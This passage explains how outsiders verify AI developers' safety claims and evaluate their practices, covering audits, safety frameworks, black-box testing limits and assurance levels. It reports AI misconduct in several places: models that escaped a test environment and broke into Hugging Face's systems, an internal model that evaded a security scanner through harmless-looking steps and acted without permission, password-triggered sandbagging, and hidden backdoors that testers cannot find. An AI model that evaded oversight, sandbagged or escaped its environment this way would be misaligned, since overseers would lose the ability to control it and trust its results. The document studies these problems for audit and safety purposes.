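The same steps apply to a company's decision to release a model, although the decision does not produce a score. Suppose an independent body's standard requires a safety committee to review test results before each release. It also requires that the committee's members not report to the managers responsible for sales, and that the committee have the power to stop a release.

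To measure this, the assessor lists every release in the past year and finds out when the committee received the test results, when it made its decision, and when the model was released. The list should come from deployment records or public announcements, because a release that bypassed the committee will not appear in its minutes. The assessor also has to decide whether giving a model to the company's own staff counts as a release, which can change the verdict. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that external testing was complete only after some period of broad internal use.

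The next step is to find out how the practice really works, which is the equivalent of attacking the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents describe what a company intended and may not match what it does. A committee may work well when everyone agrees and the launch is months away, so the assessor learns more from releases where a test result was close to a threshold, or where the committee wanted more time and managers had already announced a date. Interviews with people on both sides of such a dispute are probably the best evidence, along with emails and minutes from the time.

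Suppose the company made 12 releases. The committee reviewed 11 of them in time, but received the results for the twelfth two days after launch. The company has not met the standard, which requires a review before every release. The assessor examined all 12, so there is no margin of error to calculate. The count does not show how serious the failure was. It may be a lapse in paperwork if the twelfth release was a minor update, but if it was the company's most capable model, the committee missed the most important release decision.

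The committee's power to stop a release is harder to judge. The number of releases it has stopped is a measure with poor construct validity, because a committee with no power and a committee with no cause for concern will both have stopped none. The assessor should look for occasions when the committee objected and find out what happened next. If it never objected, the assessor can report that the written rules give the committee this power, but not that the power would work in practice.

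A committee can also follow every rule but still reason badly. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, the assessor traces the argument from the test results to the release decision. Common flaws include citing only the favourable results, treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and overestimating how hard the safeguards are for an attacker to bypass. In the invented example, a memo might argue that the model was safe to release because the safeguards blocked 99% of harmful requests, without mentioning that the requests were plainly worded.

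### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute evaluates company practices without inside access. For the latest edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They organised it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators include whether outsiders test a model before release and how well the company protects whistleblowers.

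Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. The grading scales describe absolute levels of performance, so every company could fail. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

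| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If seven experts graded a domain and one of them had graded OpenAI a full letter higher, its overall score would have risen by 1/(7 × 6), or about 0.02, probably enough for a C+.

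On release decisions, the reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. These are judgements about what the companies have written down or disclosed. An assessor would need internal records to find out whether, and how often, OpenAI's leaders have overruled the group.

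The standard behind these grades comes from outside the companies, but it is only partly written down. The Future of Life Institute gave the experts relevant provisions of the EU's code of practice for AI and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois as background, and the experts graded using their own judgement. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. Some indicators also may not measure safety practice well. One is whether the company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, but a company could disagree with that policy and still run a careful safety programme.

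The institute relies mainly on the companies' public documents and a 35-question survey on matters they rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside evaluators. It says it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Like the scores for the White House commitments, its grades partly measure disclosure, and the institute left out some important practices, including investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It also uses evidence that does not depend on the companies' word, such as safety benchmarks run by outside researchers, news reports and lawsuits. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising it publicly.

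The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may have raised their grades, since it is itself one of the indicators and the answers gave reviewers more to credit. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, so the survey could easily have decided their order. But companies that take safety more seriously may also be more willing to answer, so the ranking does not prove that answering raised grades.

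A survey answer can also be impossible to check. For the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies had commissioned independent organisations to test a particular model for dangerous capabilities before its release. xAI answered no. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI answered yes, but said it intended to share its model with certain organisations that it preferred not to name. Reviewers therefore had nobody to ask whether any testing had taken place.

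## Can a developer pass one kind of check and fail the other?

A developer can pass either check and fail the other. The invented developer's claim to have blocked 990 of 1,000 plainly worded requests was true, but its safeguards failed a standard for determined attack. The reverse would happen if the developer had misgraded 30 responses, so that the real figure was 960, and the standard allowed up to 20% of requests through instead of 1%. The published figure would then be false, but the safeguards would meet the standard because the testers got 12% of their requests through.

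| Are the claims true? | Does the developer meet the standard? | What an outsider should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The developer's account is reliable on the points the assessor checked, and the system or practice is good enough by this standard. The standard itself may still be too low. |
| Yes | No | The developer is reporting accurately on something inadequate. It needs to fix the problem, and publishing more about it will not help. |
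| No | Yes | The system may be good enough, provided the assessor measured it directly. Nobody should rely on the developer's other figures until someone has checked them. |
| No | No | The system is inadequate, and the developer's own reports are a poor guide to how serious the problem is. |

A false claim can be an honest mistake, so the assessor should check whether the errors favor the developer. If they make the developer look worse about as often as they make it look better, it is probably careless. If they all make it look better, the assessor should trust its unchecked claims much less.

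Either answer can also be "unknown", since outsiders cannot check most published claims. A developer may belong in different rows for different subjects. For example, its biology tests may be accurate while its account of its security is misleading.

### The safety framework as promise and yardstick

A developer's safety framework can contain both the claims and the standard, though the table treats them as separate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An assessor can verify part of this from records, such as whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards before the release. To check the whole commitment, the assessor also has to evaluate whether the remaining risk was small enough to meet OpenAI's own standard.

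Until recently, outsiders seldom checked even whether developers kept their promises. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that any assurance work at AI developers covered compliance with their safety frameworks. Outside assessors mostly tested particular models, and other firms certified the developers' information security.

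### The incentive to promise little

Suppose one developer promises outside testers 20 business days before every release, then keeps that promise for 11 releases but gives them only 15 days for the twelfth. A rival promises to "seek external input where appropriate" and never consults anyone. An assessor who checks only whether promises were kept would find that the first developer broke one. The assessor would find no broken promise by the rival, because nobody can show that outside input would have been appropriate. If customers compare the two results, the first developer has a reason to copy its rival's vague wording.

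Stricter verification makes this worse, since an assessor can find that the developer missed any number or date in a promise. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem in the AI market, where careful developers pay more for safety while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. They expect audits to help by making real differences in safety visible, but an audit that only checked promises would probably hide those differences.

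One remedy is for a regulator or standards body to set minimum content for every framework, such as its danger thresholds, the tests for them, the people who decide, and what the company will do if a model crosses one. A developer could then no longer skip a subject, but it could still make a weak promise about it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, complained that this sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

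Assessors can also judge the policy itself. In the example, they would report that one developer fell five days short of a demanding promise and that the other had no outside testing at all. This approach deals most directly with weak promises, and it fits Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that auditors be able to set their own criteria instead of only validating the company's chosen approach. But experts disagree about what a good policy contains, so the verdict depends heavily on who the assessors are.

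An easier remedy is to demand specific claims. If a developer promises to do something "where appropriate", an assessor can report that the promise is too vague to check instead of marking it as kept. That removes the reward for vagueness, although a specific promise can still be trivial. Developers also have an honest reason to avoid detail, since they may not know which tests and safeguards will suit a model they have yet to build. Anthropic gave a version of this reason when it rewrote its framework.

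### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to what the company's models could do. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

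Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that general pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The term currently means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic will delay as needed if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

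These promises are harder to verify than the old one. An assessor would have to establish both what Anthropic did and what it knew about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

In the new policy, Anthropic also separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers whose models could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a global catastrophe make a strong argument that the models will not do so. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic plans to publish risk reports that describe their capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet the recommendation too but does not guarantee it. An assessor could verify that Anthropic followed its plan by reading the reports, but that test would be easy to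 pass. The recommendation is a better standard for an evaluation, and Anthropic would have little reason to object to its use, having proposed it for the whole industry.

In an announcement explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said its capability thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also cited slow government action and security measures that a company might be unable to achieve alone. The policy also argues that if one developer pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

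Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that compliance would be easy, but wrote that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. It instead withdrew the commitment openly and published goals that it does not treat as binding.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard such commitments from any AI company as worthless. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defends the new system as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the old pledge was valuable to outsiders largely because it was hard to escape.

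Anthropic says it changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels. If so, an assessor would find no time when Anthropic should have paused and did not. The critics still have a reasonable complaint, because a pledge to stop under competitive pressure means little if the company can withdraw it as the pressure grows. An assessor who checked only against the current version would miss this. Assessors should compare each version with the one before and report separately on whether the company followed its policy and whether the policy became weaker. For Anthropic that would take some work, since it had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, reaching version 3.4.

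### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first launch rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging the developer's work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied this and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with safety laws, including SB 53, under which a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

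The two sides disagreed mainly about what the framework required. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, acknowledges that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High cybersecurity rating alone requires these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

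Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives some support to both sides, because its interpretation of the framework is close to the Midas Project's but qualified with "probably".

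Even on OpenAI's reading, an assessor would have had to verify that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. Its system card contains evidence both for and against such autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of long, multi-stage attacks.

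OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of skill, but for autonomy it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. A cautious standard would have used the first approach for both, especially without a good test. This criticism applies to OpenAI's policy itself, whether or not OpenAI followed it correctly.

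The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported Johnston's view that at least one of these models clearly had long-range autonomy, and that the safeguards were therefore now required even under OpenAI's reading. Neither model was GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour does not settle the February dispute.

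Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed with the experts, but acknowledged that the definition left room for argument. It refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating and said it would publish a technical report. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August.

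An assessor in such a dispute should apply the wording in force at the time of the release. If that wording has two reasonable readings, the assessor can report the result under each. Accepting the developer's later explanation of what the wording meant would let the developer choose the standard after seeing the result.

### False comfort and unchecked inputs

Some people object that verification gives false comfort, because readers take "independently verified" to mean "safe". Financial auditors call this the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what the auditor agreed to check. A clean opinion on a company's accounts means that the accounts give a fair picture of its finances, allowing for minor errors. Investors may take it to mean that the company is well run, but a badly run company can also have accurate accounts.

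The same could easily happen with Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 provides for a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A headline saying that Anthropic had passed an independent safety review would be true in a sense, but most readers would misunderstand it.

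Clearer reports would help. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure that sets out an audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and the reasoning behind them. An assessor who has only verified claims should also state, next to the conclusion, that nobody has judged whether the safeguards are adequate. But sometimes the public understands what auditors do and reasonably wants them to do more. The assessor then has to add an evaluation, because a better-worded disclaimer wouldn't meet that demand.

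Evaluation without verification has the opposite weakness, because an assessor can reason carefully from false information and reach a confident but wrong verdict. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to review some of its risk reports and comment on whether the information is sufficient, how strong the reasoning is, and where they disagree. They receive a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. Version 3.0 of the policy does not expressly require them to check the records behind the report. If a report overstated how much of the models' internal activity Anthropic monitors, a reviewer could find the argument sound without discovering the error, and the yearly review of procedures might miss it too.

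Assessors who run their own tests depend less on the developer's word, but they still need it for some things. The testers who got 12% of harmful requests through needed to know that they were attacking the same safeguards that customers would get. If the developer had secretly given them a stricter version, the failing verdict would stand, because the real safeguards would be even weaker, but a passing verdict would not show that the real safeguards were adequate. An assessor with limited time should therefore first verify the facts that could reverse the verdict. For a pass, these are usually anything the developer could have arranged to make the test easier to pass.

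## Why is public information not enough?

Outsiders can read what a developer publishes and try out its products, but verification and evaluation often require more. An assessor verifying a claim may need records of events inside the company that left no public trace. An assessor evaluating a system can test the public version, but failing to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

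### Facts that leave no public trace

Suppose a member of the public wants to check the invented developer's claim that its safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in March. Repeating the test on the public service would not show what happened in March. She could not tell whether the developer had deleted failures from its log or published the best of several runs. She also could not learn that the safety committee received one release's test results only after launch, because the date is in the company's own records.

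According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. They also note that developers sometimes use outside testers without naming them, so readers cannot ask the testers what they did.

Training is especially hard to check from outside. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces, also called chain of thought (CoT), during training, which can make them a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. A user would have had little chance of discovering this from the model's answers. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI shared an early draft of its account with Redwood and changed it to address the most important criticisms. METR has relied on developers' statements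 about this subject, but a developer that has not noticed such an accident can make a false statement in good faith.

### What a clean test result leaves open

An outsider who gets one harmful answer from a model has shown that its safeguards can fail, but getting none is much weaker evidence that they work. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. For a service that receives a million such requests a day, that would mean about 3,000 failures a day. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the ones real users send.

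In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made this asymmetry central to their case for deeper access. With black-box access, auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs, and no finite number of tests can guarantee anything about the system without further assumptions. When they wrote, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had relied on black-box access. They recommended white-box access, which lets auditors study and retrain the model itself, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

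One example is testing whether a model panders to its users' political views. An auditor with black-box access can only hold many conversations and look for pandering. An auditor who can read the model's internal activity can also check it for any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model has nothing to pander to, which is stronger evidence than many conversations without pandering. Auditors who can retrain the model can test whether dangerous knowledge the developer tried to remove comes back after training on a few new examples.

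Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves only when a prompt has a certain feature. The feature appears in one in 10,000 test prompts but one in five prompts from real users. An assessor who sends 1,000 test prompts has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of never encountering it. The assessor would then see the same results whether the failure rate in real use was zero or 20%.

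If the feature appears in a share ε of test prompts and a share δ of real ones, and the assessor sends m random test prompts, Srivastava's lower bound on the average error in the worst case is

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m,

where L is the difference in harm between prompts with and without the feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. With L equal to 1, the bound in this example is about 0.045. Whatever method the assessor uses to estimate the failure rate in real use, there is some model for which the estimate will be wrong by at least 4.5 percentage points on average. To have a 95% chance of encountering the feature even once, the assessor would need about 30,000 prompts.

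Testing can miss a feature that changes a model's behaviour even when nobody has hidden it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data included few snowy roads and whose owner lives where it always snows. Assessors can choose their prompts, so one who thinks of snow can test for it. The result is therefore most worrying for features that nobody has thought of or that someone has concealed. Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model could contain a harmful behaviour that only the holder of a secret key can trigger and that no efficient black-box tester could find. These are worst cases from a single-author preprint. They show what testing cannot rule out, but do not estimate how often real models behave this way.

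### Safeguards and hidden abilities

Public access is usually even weaker than the black-box access that Casper and colleagues criticised, because the public gets a model with its safeguards on. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that when a closed system refuses a request, a researcher cannot easily tell whether a filter caught it, the model declined, or the user interface cut off the answer.

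Whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is only blocked from showing it matters if someone steals the model or gets past its filter. If only the filter keeps a model from explaining how to make a poison, the model becomes dangerous once the filter is gone. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warned that safeguards can hide a model's abilities from public testers, and that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too little data for a reliable result. They recommended letting evaluators use versions that do not refuse, and read the chain of thought to distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw chain of thought and the "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, but had to sign a non-disclosure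 agreement.

Even a model without safeguards can conceal an ability by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether assessors could detect it. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

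The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, with up to 80 more hours, it could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the sandbagger it had missed. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

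The probes did better than the black-box methods, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered the probes. Inside access therefore helped the assessors measure what the models could do, but was much less help in identifying which ones were sandbagging. The red team had trained its models to fool the assessors, which may have made them harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident. But the training remedy may work less well on a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. The experiment involved one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, so it cannot establish how often either kind of method would succeed.

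### Why non-public information will matter more

Brundage and colleagues give four reasons to expect non-public information to become more important. One is that developers may use some dangerous systems only inside the company, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that summer in which staff had limited access to an unreleased model designed to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. Public testers could not have found these failures because they did not have the model. OpenAI acknowledged in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

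Developers may also publish less as more criminals and governments misuse AI, because describing a model's weaknesses can help people exploit them. They already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Since this secrecy is often justified, stricter publication rules could not fully replace an assessor who reads the material in confidence.

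The third reason is complexity. If several models work together on a problem, their final answer may reveal little about how they reached it or where the process could go wrong. This reason relies on a forecast about how companies will build AI systems, and it is probably the most speculative of the four.

Finally, more capable models may be better at deceiving people and more likely to underperform strategically, which would make their visible behaviour less reliable evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some tests of their behaviour. Assessors with inside access face this problem too, but they at least have a chance of noticing that awareness in the model's reasoning.

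### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An assessor can examine one system thoroughly and describe it accurately, but still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An assessor may examine only the most visible or best-behaved system, an error called portfolio blindness. A developer typically has many versions of its models, including research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An assessor who examined only OpenAI's public products that summer could have reported on them accurately and still missed the internal model that OpenAI had to pause.

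Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after the assessment. Brundage and colleagues mention new tools, looser filters, and rules that send some users' requests to a different model. If the invented developer let its model search the web a month after the testers got 12% of their requests through, that figure might no longer hold, even if the model was the same. Changes can also make a system safer. Before restoring limited access to its internal model, OpenAI rebuilt the safety system around it and worked on reducing the model's tendency to act without permission, so an assessment from before the pause would have been out of date.

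Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. OpenAI described how its internal model got around a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. An assessor who tested the scanner and the approval rules only on single actions might have passed them both. The model had written, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was trying to circumvent the scanner, so an assessor with access to the whole record could have found the evidence. Judging components separately can also make a system look more dangerous than it is, because strong controls can make a system with a worrying model fairly safe.

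The fourth error, which Brundage and colleagues call boundary mismatch, occurs when a company protects its public product well but not its trade secrets. It might check every customer's identity and monitor for abuse, yet leave its model weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who took the weights could run the model without any of the public safeguards. At least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and Brundage and colleagues think there are probably more cases that are not public.

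To avoid these errors, the assessor needs a reliable list of the company's systems and the connections between them, which outsiders would struggle to compile. White-box access to a single model would not prevent any of these errors. Examining the whole company is expensive, but a narrow assessment is still useful if the assessor states exactly which system and configuration it covered.

### The case for public testing

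Public testing has advantages that deeper access does not replace. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. Auditors do not need to understand how the system works, they can easily repeat their questions, and the answers reflect how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access.

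Public testing may not show how a model behaves in practice, since the model may act differently when it detects a test. But public testers at least know that they are using the same product as customers. METR's railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol was better for finding out what the model could do, but worse for finding out what an ordinary user could get from it.

Other people can also check a public test. If a researcher publishes her prompts, a sceptic can try them right away, though the developer may already have changed the system. But when an assessor has seen confidential records, readers usually have to trust her. A public tester also doesn't need the developer's invitation, so she has less reason to worry about whether she will get another one.

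Independent researchers have found important flaws this way. Longpre and colleagues list vulnerabilities in languages with little training data, many kinds of jailbreak, and ways to use a developer's own customisation service to remove a model's safety training without being detected. Companies' safety teams may be too small or too uniform to anticipate everything that users around the world will try.

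Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator with a model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators might reveal weaknesses in a company's filters, or unintentionally pass one developer's knowledge to a competitor. Even limited information about the probabilities behind a model's word choices can help someone work out the model's size and design.

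Casper and colleagues think developers can keep these risks manageable by letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the model, or by having them work on company premises under confidentiality agreements. They point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This argument is reasonable for a few carefully chosen auditors, but extending such access to every academic who wants to test a model would be harder. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards take staff time, which companies may not have.

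### Legal protection for independent researchers

Testers who rely on public access may still need the developer to tolerate their work. Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and researchers also feared lawsuits. Drawing on informal discussions with colleagues, the paper describes people who delayed their work, chose less controversial subjects, or shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence is anecdotal, and it would be difficult to count the studies that researchers were too afraid to do.

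Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily offer two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action by the company if they followed its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would prevent the company from suspending their accounts for running tests. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, they suggested that companies either let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who receives a protected account or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Some companies already had researcher access programmes, but a company that selects its own critics may favour those who share its values.

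Legislators could provide firmer protection. US Department of Justice guidance from 2022 already advised against prosecuting good-faith security research, but many tests of AI models have nothing to do with security. At a workshop in October 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly cover research into bias, discrimination, toxicity and other harmful outputs, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. The blog also reported that Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said there that AI lacks the settled rules software security has about whom to tell about a flaw and when, even though a flaw in one model can affect every company that builds on it.

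In 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended safe harbours for both independent research and auditing. They would limit these protections to people who follow established best practices, and they want to avoid cases where nobody is liable for harm.

A safe harbour would protect researchers who test the public product, but it would not give them access to anything more. Longpre and colleagues noted that rigorous research often also requires things that closed systems rarely provide, such as the model from before its safety training and a copy that stays fixed during the study.

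## How much access does each conclusion need?

How much an assessor needs to see depends on what they want to conclude. An assessor needs only the records of one test to confirm that a developer's safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, but needs an account of everything the developer's computers did to confirm that it has trained no model in secret. Deep access costs money and exposes trade secrets, so assessors have good reason to ask only for what a conclusion requires.

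Accountants already match their conclusions to the work they have done. When they give reasonable assurance, as in an ordinary audit of annual accounts, they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair. When they give limited assurance, they do less work, often mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and state only that they noticed nothing to suggest a material error. For the developer's test, reasonable assurance would be "the figure of 990 is correct", and limited assurance would be "we saw nothing to suggest that the figure of 990 is wrong". According to Brundage and colleagues, the aviation and nuclear industries also use the idea of reasonable assurance.

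### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with reasoning traces; some internal documents; written representations | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
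| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use and release decisions; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any record or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

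With grey-box access, an assessor sees some of a model's internals, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. The cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty", and the forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment starts soon.

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, try briefly to break the safeguards, read what the company gives them and interview a few key staff. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is limited assurance in the accountants' sense. The auditors could miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, a written policy that nobody follows, or a system the company did not mention, and they would probably not detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit.

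Auditors at AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, look for sandbagging, check that the models they examined are the ones in use, and compare the release records with what staff say happened. They could then report that they had reproduced the developer's capability tests and that the developer had followed its release procedure for a particular model. They would still assume that their samples were representative and that the developer was not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret project.

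The step up to AAL-3 is large because the auditors have to know that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and leave little trace. AAL-3 auditors may therefore examine any system, and they review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. With a full account of the company's computing, they could state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. They could still be fooled if someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips, or if several parties conspired.

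AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side may expect the other to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. The auditors could then determine whether a company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even if it had tried hard to evade them. The remaining risks would be a completely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

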